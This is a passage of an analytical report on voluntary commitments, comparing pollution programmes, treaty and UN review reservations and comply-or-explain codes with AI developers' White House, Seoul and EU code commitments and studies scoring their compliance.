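Companies that joined cut their releases by 11 percentage points more than those that did not, but the gap disappears among listed companies. This suggests that much of the overall gap came from the kind of company that joined, although the listed sample is far smaller and may be unusual in other ways.

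Vidovic and Khanna then looked only at plants whose parent company had joined, and compared those that had made their own commitment to the EPA with those that had not. After allowing for each plant's past releases and its likelihood of committing, they found that commitment had no significant effect. This method avoids comparing participating companies with quite different outsiders. But if a parent company joined and then ordered cuts at all its plants, the comparison would show no difference even though the programme had worked. The result is better evidence that a plant's own commitment added little than that the whole programme failed.

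Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, found that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster, though the effect was weaker with company-level participation data. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find voluntary programmes effective, while others, "with equal conviction", find them useless or worse. A moderate benefit from 33/50 is plausible, but Khanna and Damon's 28% looks too high for the programme as a whole.

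Any benefit may also have depended on regulators. The EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that joining would not reduce inspections. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators did relax their scrutiny of participants, and that companies joined partly because they expected this. Lighter scrutiny may therefore have been an informal reward in a programme with no formal rewards or penalties.

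### Climate Challenge

American electricity companies created Climate Challenge with the US Department of Energy in 1994, when the Clinton administration was considering tradable limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The department said that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each company chose its own commitment for the year 2000 and could leave without penalty.

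Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned companies. Of these, 62 signed at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. Early joiners tended to come from states whose members of Congress more often voted for environmental laws. These companies also spent more on regulatory proceedings, had closer links to the trade association and had already invested more in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less in controls than even the companies that never joined.

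To correct for these differences, Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated each company's probability of joining early, joining late or staying out. They then used those probabilities to explain the company's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants. Only early joiners had significantly lower emissions. A similar split appears in later scores of AI companies, grouped by when they signed voluntary commitments.

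Decoupling is a reasonable explanation for the late joiners. They faced less political pressure, and by October 1996 the Department of Energy was announcing that participants had promised almost half of the national reduction pledged in 1992. A company could then join a successful programme and expect its own lack of effort to go unnoticed. Staying out had also become more embarrassing, since a campaign group had listed Virginia Power among the worst polluters partly because it had not joined.

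The finding that early joiners cut their emissions is weaker than it first appears. For an average company, the estimate implies a fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour by 2000, or about 70%. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report a decrease of 14.1%, which matches the estimate only if it is the total fall divided by five years. A 70% fall is hard to believe because the companies in the sample generated an average of 78% of their electricity from fossil fuels.

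The early joiners may have had lower emissions before the programme began. The study models the level of each company's emissions, not the change since then. Companies in states with greener voting records may also have burned more gas and less coal, which emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity. The study accounts for the share of fossil fuels but not the mix of coal and gas. The finding of no clear overall effect is more reliable, and an earlier study of the programme's first two years also found none.

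### Results across programmes, and the nuclear exception

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined results from several voluntary environmental programmes in a 2008 meta-analysis covering more than 30,000 firms. Non-participants improved their environmental performance by 7.7% more than participants did. In programmes where participants monitored themselves, the gap was 24%. The meta-analysis is older than several of the studies above, and its results reflect any errors the original researchers made in correcting for firms' choice to join. It does not support the idea that voluntary programmes usually reduce pollution, though it would be risky to conclude that they cause it.

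The larger gap for self-monitored programmes suggests that outside checks help. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, so the pollution estimates describe an earlier, weaker version of the programme.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute inspects its members' plants. It twice gave its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

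The nuclear companies had other reasons to cooperate. There were few of them, regulation limited competition between them, and another serious accident at any plant could have threatened them all. Nearly all of the companies belonged to the institute, so nobody can compare its members with similar companies that stayed out.

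## What reservations do to treaties, reviews and codes

A company that joined Responsible Care accepted all six codes, whether or not it intended to follow them. But treaties, United Nations reviews and other corporate codes often let a participant join while stating which parts it will not carry out. Such a reservation may honestly tell others what to expect, or it may let the participant take credit for joining and then do nothing.

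### Two readings of a reservation

Suppose one council leaves privately owned blocks out of its inspections because it has no legal right to enter them, while another promises to inspect every block "subject to local conditions". Tenants can tell which blocks the first council will inspect, but not which ones the second will.

Both readings predict that parties will neglect the parts they entered reservations to, so a low implementation rate for those parts doesn't favor either one, though the two differ on other points.

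| | If reservations are honest | If reservations are cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who enters most of them | Parties that usually keep their promises | Parties with poor records |
| Wording | Narrow and tied to an obstacle | Broad enough to excuse anything |
| Commitments without a reservation | Mostly carried out | Neglected as well |
| When the obstacle disappears | The party withdraws the reservation | The party keeps it |

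The best test is how a party treats the commitments it made without reservation, but most research covers who enters reservations and to what. An honest reservation can also do harm. If public pressure would otherwise have made the first council seek a right of entry, its candour has left private tenants without inspections.

### How a treaty reservation works

A treaty reservation is a statement by which a state, on joining, excludes or changes the legal effect of particular provisions for itself. The rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969:

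1. The state submits its reservation when it signs or ratifies.
2. The reservation is permissible unless the treaty forbids it or it is incompatible with the treaty's "object and purpose".
3. Other states normally have twelve months to object, and silence counts as acceptance.
4. Between the reserving state and a state that accepts the reservation, the change applies in both directions.
5. The reserving state can withdraw it at any time.

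The object-and-purpose test dates from 1951, when the International Court of Justice advised that a state could join the Genocide Convention despite some members' objections to its reservation, as long as the reservation was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Some treaties repeat the test. Article 91 of the CMW, the UN convention on migrant workers, bars incompatible reservations and allows a state to withdraw a reservation by notifying the Secretary-General.

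The test is hard to apply because usually no court rules on it, so each state judges for itself. When Saudi Arabia joined the convention on discrimination against women in 2000, it declared itself not bound by any term that contradicted Islamic law. Several European governments objected that nobody could tell what it had accepted, but they still treated the treaty as in force between them and Saudi Arabia. The two-way effect doesn't discourage such reservations either. Under a trade treaty, a state that keeps a tariff may face one in return, but Sweden would gain nothing by responding to Saudi Arabia's reservation by denying rights to women in Sweden.

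A reservation can also be quite precise. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed before age 18. American states continued to do so until the Supreme Court stopped them in 2005. The reservation was a good guide to American conduct, and critics thought it defeated part of the treaty's purpose.

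### Who enters reservations to human rights treaties

*Qualified Ratification* (Neumayer, 2007) tested two explanations for reservations on six core human rights treaties. Liberal democracies should enter more reservations than other countries if countries that take rights seriously use them to allow for their differences, and fewer if reservations mainly weaken the treaties. Democracies entered more, which supports the first explanation. However, the count also included "understandings" and "declarations", in which a state may only explain how it interprets a clause.

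Hill (2016), in *Avoiding Obligation*, argues that governments use reservations to avoid obligations that would have consequences. In his account, reservations most benefit governments whose domestic law limits them less than the treaty would and whose courts are likely to enforce the treaty. McKibben and Western, in *‘Reserved Ratification’*, similarly argue that executives enter reservations to prevent domestic challenges to their policies.

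Reservations also depend on the treaty's wording. In *Reserving Rights* (2020), Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky recorded reservations paragraph by paragraph in ten human rights treaties. As they expected, states reserved most often against provisions that impose strong, precise obligations and require domestic action.

These findings are easier to reconcile than the arguments about them. A dictator who controls the courts can ratify any treaty because nobody will hold him to it, while a democratic government has to read the text carefully. Democracies may therefore enter more reservations because treaties constrain them more, whether or not they are more sincere. Their reservations may also honestly state which obligations they want to avoid, in which case Neumayer and Hill are both right.

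This research explains why states enter reservations, so it shows little about what they do afterwards. Comparing the records of states with and without reservations would mislead. Neumayer's earlier study, *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?*, found that ratification is typically more likely to bring improvement the more democratic a country is. Democracies also enter more reservations, so reservations could appear to improve conduct when democracy was responsible. A fair test would compare similar countries' conduct on the same provision, where only some had reserved against it.

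### Supported and noted recommendations

The Universal Periodic Review comes closer to such a test because each recommendation receives a response. Since 2008, every UN member has answered questions about its human rights record roughly every four and a half years. Other governments make recommendations, and the state under review decides which to "support". It can only "note" the rest because the founding resolution has no category for rejection, but most people treat "noted" as a refusal.

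*Beyond promises* (2014), by UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that follows the reviews, is the largest study of what happened after them. It asked governments, campaign groups, national human rights institutions and UN agencies about 20,452 recommendations to 165 countries, two and a half years after each country's first review. It received comments on 11,527 of the recommendations.

| Response | Fully implemented | Partly implemented | Not implemented | Not assessed |
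| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 21% | 34% | 41% | 4% |
| Noted | 5% | 14% | 77% | 4% |
| Voluntary pledge by the state | 35% | 32% | 21% | 12% |

States had acted on 55% of the recommendations they supported and 19% of those they noted, compared with 48% overall. Support is a weak signal because states support about three quarters of the recommendations they receive, so knowing that a state supported one raises the estimated chance of action by only seven points. Knowing that a state only noted a recommendation lowers the estimate by 29 points, so a refusal to support is much more informative, as the honest reading predicts.

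Some of that gap comes from which recommendations states choose to support. *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK* (Lane, 2026) gives support rates for five kinds of recommendation in the first cycle, and the table shows them alongside UPR Info's figures for action.

| What the recommendation asks | Supported | Action by mid-term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seek help or share information | 97% | 53% |
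| Continue existing work | 95% | 64% |
| Consider a change | 60% | 47% |
| Take general action | 82% | 52% |
| Take a specific action | 56% | 35% |

A state asked to "continue advancing" against torture can say yes and carry on as before. It is far more likely to resist a request to commute every death sentence. If action depended only on the kind of recommendation, and not on whether the state supported or noted it, these figures, weighted by how common each kind was, would imply action on about 49% of supported recommendations and 42% of noted ones. That gap is seven points, whereas UPR Info found a gap of 36.

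The kind of request therefore explains only a small part of the difference, but the categories are crude. A recommendation to pass a specific law may reach one government that has already drafted the bill and another that would never consider it. The first will support the recommendation and pass the law, but the review will have changed nothing. The 36 points therefore probably measure mostly how well states predict their own behaviour. Lane criticises studies that treat implementation as proof that the review worked.

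A state's response to a recommendation can also depend on which state makes it. In its 2018 review, China supported a recommendation from Mali to move towards ratifying the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but only noted a similar one from South Korea. Because the answers differed, one of them was a poor guide to what China would do about the Covenant.

Who judges implementation matters as much here as it did for British inquiries. Most of UPR Info's information came from campaign groups, which tend to be critical. The Universal Rights Group, a research organisation, used governments' own reports for 74 countries about four years after their reviews. According to Lane, it found that states had fully or partly implemented 68% of recommendations and fully implemented 48%, compared with UPR Info's 18% for full implementation. Lane averages the two studies to get a more objective picture,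 but an average is accurate only if the two biases are about equal, and governments in the Universal Rights Group's study had also had longer to act. UPR Info's figure of 48% for full or partial implementation may be too high, because it falls to 27% if states did nothing about the recommendations on which nobody commented. Lane knows of no comparable study of several countries for later cycles.

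Research on reproductive health shows the same dependence on self-reporting. Gilmore, Mora and colleagues (2015) found that 61% of states in seven sessions reported action on at least three quarters of the recommendations they had accepted in this field, but warn that the action did not necessarily match what the recommendations intended. They also found action on six recommendations that states had noted and 80 that states had answered unclearly or not at all. They often found this action in reports by the UN or campaign groups, not in the government's own.

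The timing of reviews gives better evidence on whether the review itself changes anything, because the Human Rights Council set it by lottery. States reviewed early should therefore resemble those reviewed later. *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025), a working paper, compares the two groups. Reviews made states more likely to release political prisoners and to prosecute officials for past abuses, but less likely to set up truth commissions, which might have exposed more abuses. They had no detectable effect on overall respect for human rights. Governments under scrutiny seem to choose visible reforms and avoid ones that would produce new evidence against them. Schmidt does not test whether supporting a recommendation makes a state carry it out, and no lottery has decided which recommendations states support.

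### Why a state says no

Some refusals are temporary. In October 2011 Ireland declined to support a recommendation that it legislate to implement a European court's judgment on abortion, saying it was about to appoint an expert group and did not want to pre-empt the group's findings. By mid-term it reported that the law was in place. Denmark noted 51 recommendations in 2011 and announced three years later that it accepted 20 of them.

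Other refusals look permanent. States had not implemented 46 of the 51 recommendations on freedom of movement in UPR Info's data. UPR Info suggests that governments that centralise power find controls on movement especially hard to give up. The word "noted" covers both these cases and Ireland's, so an outsider needs to know the reason for a refusal to tell them apart.

Gilmore and colleagues found that states often gave no reason for refusing recommendations to change laws and policies. Lane read the comments of the 14 states whose reviews the Council considered in one session in 2024. Some justified their refusals reasonably clearly, while others said only that they had noted the recommendations. New Zealand submitted an annex with detailed reasons for each one.

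In 2023, France added its own category, partial acceptance. Geneva Centre's *Universal Periodic Review Outcomes* (2023) reports that France accepted 274 of 355 recommendations, noted 47 and accepted 34 in part. Its ambassador explained that in some cases France could not endorse the whole recommendation, in others it had already implemented it although the wording implied otherwise, and in others it faced legal or constitutional obstacles. These situations are very different, since a recommendation that France has already carried out needs no follow-up, whereas a constitutional obstacle may last for decades.

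Reformers now want the Council's final session on each country to cover such details. UPR Info (2026) proposes that states use it to announce priorities, timelines and arrangements for coordinating the work they have accepted. Magazzeni (2026), who ran the UN office responsible for the reviews from 2017 to 2023, wants states to present implementation plans there so that campaign groups can judge how committed the government is. Both proposals would make a state's support for a recommendation more informative, but they would do little to explain a refusal.

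### Comply or explain

In 1992, after several corporate scandals, a committee chaired by Adrian Cadbury published a code of good practice for British company boards. It recommended, for example, that a board should not concentrate power in one person, which later versions turned into a rule against one person serving as both chair and chief executive. A listed company may depart from the code's detailed provisions, but the stock exchange's rules require it to disclose and explain this in its annual report. Only the duty to report is therefore binding. Shareholders judge the explanation and can vote against the directors if they find it inadequate.

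Marks & Spencer, a large retailer, used the system roughly as Cadbury intended. In 2008 it made its chief executive, Stuart Rose, chairman as well. The board named the provision it was breaking, said it needed time to prepare a successor, and promised to end the arrangement by July 2011. Some large shareholders objected publicly, and more than a fifth declined to back him at that year's annual meeting. The company appointed a separate chief executive in 2010.

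Most explanations were much worse. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud examined 245 large British companies from 1998 to 2004 in *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010). Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often used standard phrases that revealed nothing about their circumstances. In related work on the same companies, Arcot and Bruno found no explanation in about one in six cases of non-compliance, and only a general one in about half. For example, a company might write that its board considered the arrangement to be in shareholders' best interests, without saying why.

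Arcot and Bruno also found that companies with a genuine reason for departing from the code performed better than the rest, including those that complied in full. This supports the honest reading for the minority that explained their departures properly. Well-run companies may write better explanations, so the finding doesn't show that departing from the code made them successful. But an investor who marked down every company with a reservation would have penalised some of the best performers.

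The Financial Reporting Council, the regulator that maintains the code, reviews a sample of annual reports each year. In 2021 it advised companies that depart from the code to give the background, a convincing rationale, any risks and the date by which they expect to comply. It had found that some companies claimed full compliance when the rest of the report showed otherwise. It has repeatedly raised the quality of explanations in later reviews, three decades after they became part of the code.

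### What makes a reservation informative

A reservation has to name the clause it affects, or outsiders can't tell what the party still promises. Colonial powers had to be this specific under the Forced Labour Convention, and an AI developer that signs one chapter of the European Union's code of practice also shows which chapters it has left out. Saudi Arabia's reservation, however, applied to any article that might conflict with another body of law, which left every article in doubt.

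When a reservation gives a specific reason, others can test that reason and notice when it no longer applies. Ireland's reason for declining the recommendation on abortion law, for example, lapsed when its expert group reported. A reason such as "local conditions" can't lapse, because it refers to no particular fact.

An end date helps even when the reason for a reservation is weak, because the party is then postponing an obligation rather than refusing it, and others can see if it misses the date. When Ireland ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it accepted the principles on separating different groups of prisoners but reserved the right to achieve them "progressively". That wording sets no deadline, so it allows Ireland to make steady progress or none.

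Someone other than the reserving party also has to read the reservation and be able to respond. Under "obedezco pero no cumplo", officials had to send their reasons to a king who could reject them. Governments that enter treaty reservations answer mainly to other governments, and *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* finds that pressure from those other governments encourages states to withdraw reservations.

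The reviewer probably matters most. From the start, the British code required companies to name the provision they were not following and give a reason. Many still supplied stock phrases, because few shareholders own enough of any one company to make reading its explanations worthwhile. Marks & Spencer's large shareholders did read its explanation, and they could hold the board to the date it had given them.

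## AI developers' commitments, 2023 to 2025

Marks & Spencer's shareholders could see whether one man still held both jobs, but outsiders can check much less of what an AI developer promises because the company holds nearly all the evidence. It trains the model, chooses the safety tests, keeps the results, runs the security that protects the model from theft, and decides when to release it. A government that wants to inspect an unreleased model usually has to ask the company for access.

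Voluntary commitments don't always work. At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

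### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to make sure products were safe before release, secure their systems and earn the public's trust.

The July 2023 commitments covered only new models more powerful than any the industry had released, so they did not apply to a company's new model if a rival had already released a stronger one. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best, so that the commitments also applied to companies well behind the leaders.

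The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The administration promised to keep reminding them of their responsibilities and to "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". Like Canning's warning to the West Indian assemblies, this promise did not specify a law or a date. The White House also did not set up a system for checking what the companies did.

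### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence on each indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company received a point only if its publications showed that it had done what the indicator described.

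The table lists the commitments and some of the results. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Commitment | Indicators | What companies could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | All 16 belonged to a forum for this, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a US government institute direct access to models |
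| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 8 companies scored zero |
| Help people identify AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 14 companies scored full marks |
| Publish models' capabilities, limits and proper uses | 7 | All 16 reported capabilities |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
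| Use AI on major social problems and educate the public | 3 | None showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |

The average score was 53.3% in the results section of the study's conference version, 54% in that version's abstract, and 52% in a draft that Wang and colleagues released in August 2025. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

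Companies averaged 17% for protecting model weights, by far the lowest average for any commitment. (The conference version also gives 22.9%, but the average could not exceed 20.8%, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators.) Marks for identifying AI-generated content were high partly because many of the companies did not make audio or image models and received the points automatically. Companies that did make them still averaged about 84%.

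The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. A similar gap separated early and late joiners in Climate Challenge. Wang and colleagues note that the July signatories had longer to publish evidence, but they suspect that these companies' business already fitted the commitments better, because the September signatories had also had 15 months.

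Six of the seven early signatories were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%. Forum membership earned most members a point for sharing information on risks, but one point out of 30 explains little of their lead. The commitments suited large developers, whereas some later signatories largely did not develop models and had few model weights to protect.

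### Why these are scores for disclosure

A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies have an especially good reason to withhold details about security, because describing how they guard their model weights could help someone steal them. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have published something without much risk.

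The scores can also be too generous. The researchers counted only what companies published about themselves, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Clinicians usually overstated their own adherence to guidelines, and companies have at least as much reason to overstate theirs.

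The vague wording of the commitments made scoring harder. For example, it is unclear exactly what "advancing privacy" requires. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time on yes-or-no questions where about half the answers are yes.

The study also does not measure whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies that want customers would do that anyway. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, about three weeks before Donald Trump took office and revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI. The commitments remained in place, but a binding federal law had probably become less likely, and the scores would not show whether companies then did less.

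Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments:

1. Make each commitment precise, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company has met it.
2. Tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain.
3. Let the public verify what companies do, for example by requiring a report six months after signing on the action taken for each commitment.

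In 2024, the White House partly followed the second recommendation in a separate set of commitments on sexual imagery, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its actions to its commitments. The third recommendation would be the most useful, but only if companies' reports contained evidence that outsiders could check. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for rewarding people who report security flaws without saying whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

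### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

The next major set of commitments included a fixed deadline for publishing a document, which made it much easier to count who had complied. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a company's own policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), set the next summit as the deadline, which met in Paris on 10 February 2025.

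Each signatory promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. If it couldn't keep them below, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This went further than the White House commitments, which did not require a company to stop anything.

The text also allowed any signatory to change its approach as the science developed, provided that it published its reasons. A signatory could withhold information if it judged for itself that disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to an extent that outweighed the benefit to society.

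Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so they can't count as results of the Seoul promise, although Google DeepMind's came only days earlier and may have anticipated it. Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its framework in the summer of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, published theirs in the first half of February 2025. By about the deadline, nine of the original 16 companies had a finished framework, including six of the 13 that had none before Seoul. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft.

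Five companies published within about a week of one another, which is good evidence that the deadline had some effect. Some might have written a framework eventually, but they are unlikely to have finished at the same time by chance.

Four more organisations joined after the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list in February 2025. One of the four, the start-up Magic, already had a policy. Another, the chip maker NVIDIA, still had none in March 2025, according to a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. NVIDIA published its framework later that year, and xAI finished its own in August.

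By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks. Six signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones.

Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded in February that most signatories had fallen short on at least one part of the promise, including Meta, which had published on time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), updated in December 2025, lists which policies contain each of several elements, and combining its entries gives a stricter count.

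| Test | Signatories that passed |
| --- | --- |
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 |
| Published a safety framework | 12 |
| Framework has capability thresholds | 9 |
| Framework has thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The implementation rate is therefore 60% if any framework counts, but 30% if the framework has to contain the central promise. Both figures measure only what the companies wrote. A company meets the last criterion by stating when it would stop, but outsiders still have to trust the company's own tests to show when it has reached that point.

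### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, examined the wording much more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They based their 65 criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. Each of these four areas made up a quarter of the total score.

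They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%, where 10% meant the company barely mentioned the subject and 50% meant it covered the subject moderately well. They gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Eight companies appear in both this assessment and the White House scores.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 |
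| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The companies rank in a similar order in both studies, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top and NVIDIA and Cohere at the bottom. The scores themselves are not comparable, because one public document could earn a full point in the first study, whereas scores in the second depended on how thoroughly a company had written its policy. OpenAI's lower score in the second column therefore does not mean its conduct had worsened.

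The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, and Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. That gap is a stronger criticism than the low scores themselves because at least one company had already adopted each of those provisions, though a provision that suits OpenAI might not suit a much smaller developer.

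The largest gap was in governance, where a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%, but the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most did not describe an executive specifically responsible for risk. Neither arrangement depends on unsolved scientific problems. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, but that is much harder because nobody can confidently estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Companies used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them.

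SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed this and published the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously. The rankings also depend on what assessors count. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment, while two other assessments that looked at wider safety practices placed Google DeepMind higher.

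The assessment covers promises, so a company that wrote a detailed policy and ignored it would still score well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share the results of its safety tests but released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They add that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded specific thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published a month later, omitted those thresholds.

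METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with thresholds, because the final text mentions quantitative thresholds that xAI "may utilize". The two groups apply different tests, and the stricter one seems better, since a company can't breach a threshold it has only said it may use. Other companies also weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear explanation, although the Seoul text required one. Several rewrote their frameworks more thoroughly in 2026.

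### The EU code: full signatures, one chapter and a refusal

The European Union, by contrast, attached a voluntary code to a binding law. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and companies with models already on the market had two more years to comply. The European Commission could start enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

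Independent experts wrote the code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of the most advanced models. Companies responded in quite different ways.

| Company | Response | Stated objections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others | Signed all three chapters | |
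| Google | Signed all three chapters | Departures from copyright law, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Copyright terms an "over-reach"; other parts harmful to innovation |
| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty; measures that go beyond the Act |

*Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Google announced its decision on 30 July. Google's concerns excluded none of the code's terms, so they were closer to the declarations that some governments attach to treaties than to reservations in the strict sense. Google had accepted the text but was preparing to argue about what it required. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it expressed hopes for the code "as applied" and promised to work with the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, to keep the code proportionate.

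xAI's reservation was real and unusually clear. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes the company's statement of 31 July, which called parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". But xAI objected to the content of the other chapters instead of naming an obstacle that might disappear, so nobody can tell when, if ever, it would sign them. The better test of whether the reservation was honest is how xAI carries out the chapter it did sign, and its handling of its own framework that summer is not encouraging.

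On 18 July, Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, where falling short carried no penalty, but it would not sign a code that a regulator would use to judge its compliance with a law. This fits Hill's argument that governments avoid treaty obligations that would have consequences. But Meta may simply have disliked the code's terms, which covered subjects the earlier commitments did not. The copyright terms alone probably don't explain the refusal, since Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did.

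### What signing changed in law

The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they signed, so it binds Meta as well as Google. Signing changed how a company could show compliance and how closely the regulator would examine it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission will focus on whether they follow it. A company that does not sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that opts out of a chapter cannot rely on the code for that chapter, so xAI has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

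This resembles the British code for company boards, except that a regulator, rather than thousands of scattered shareholders, reads the explanations. It also openly offers less scrutiny in return for joining, which companies seem to have expected informally from the 33/50 programme. Unlike in Segerson and Miceli's model, the law already existed, and the AI code mainly offered a cheaper and more predictable way to obey it.

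The Commission said that the AI Office would presume good faith if a new signatory did not carry out all its commitments immediately, and would not necessarily treat it as having broken them. A signatory can also withdraw at any time, but it then loses the code's legal benefits, whereas a company that abandoned the Seoul commitments risked only criticism.

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI for one chapter. The full signatories included Mistral AI, a French developer that had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework and still had not published one in December 2025. The code's safety chapter requires providers of the most advanced models to give the AI Office a framework. If Mistral's models fall into that group, the Commission may obtain the framework that Mistral promised at Seoul,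 though the public won't necessarily see it.

### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary commitments are much faster than legislation. The White House got the first seven companies to sign less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. The White House was faster partly because it asked for less, as the enforcement view of treaties would predict. But a modest promise in 2023 may have been better than none, particularly on red-teaming, which several companies could show they had done.

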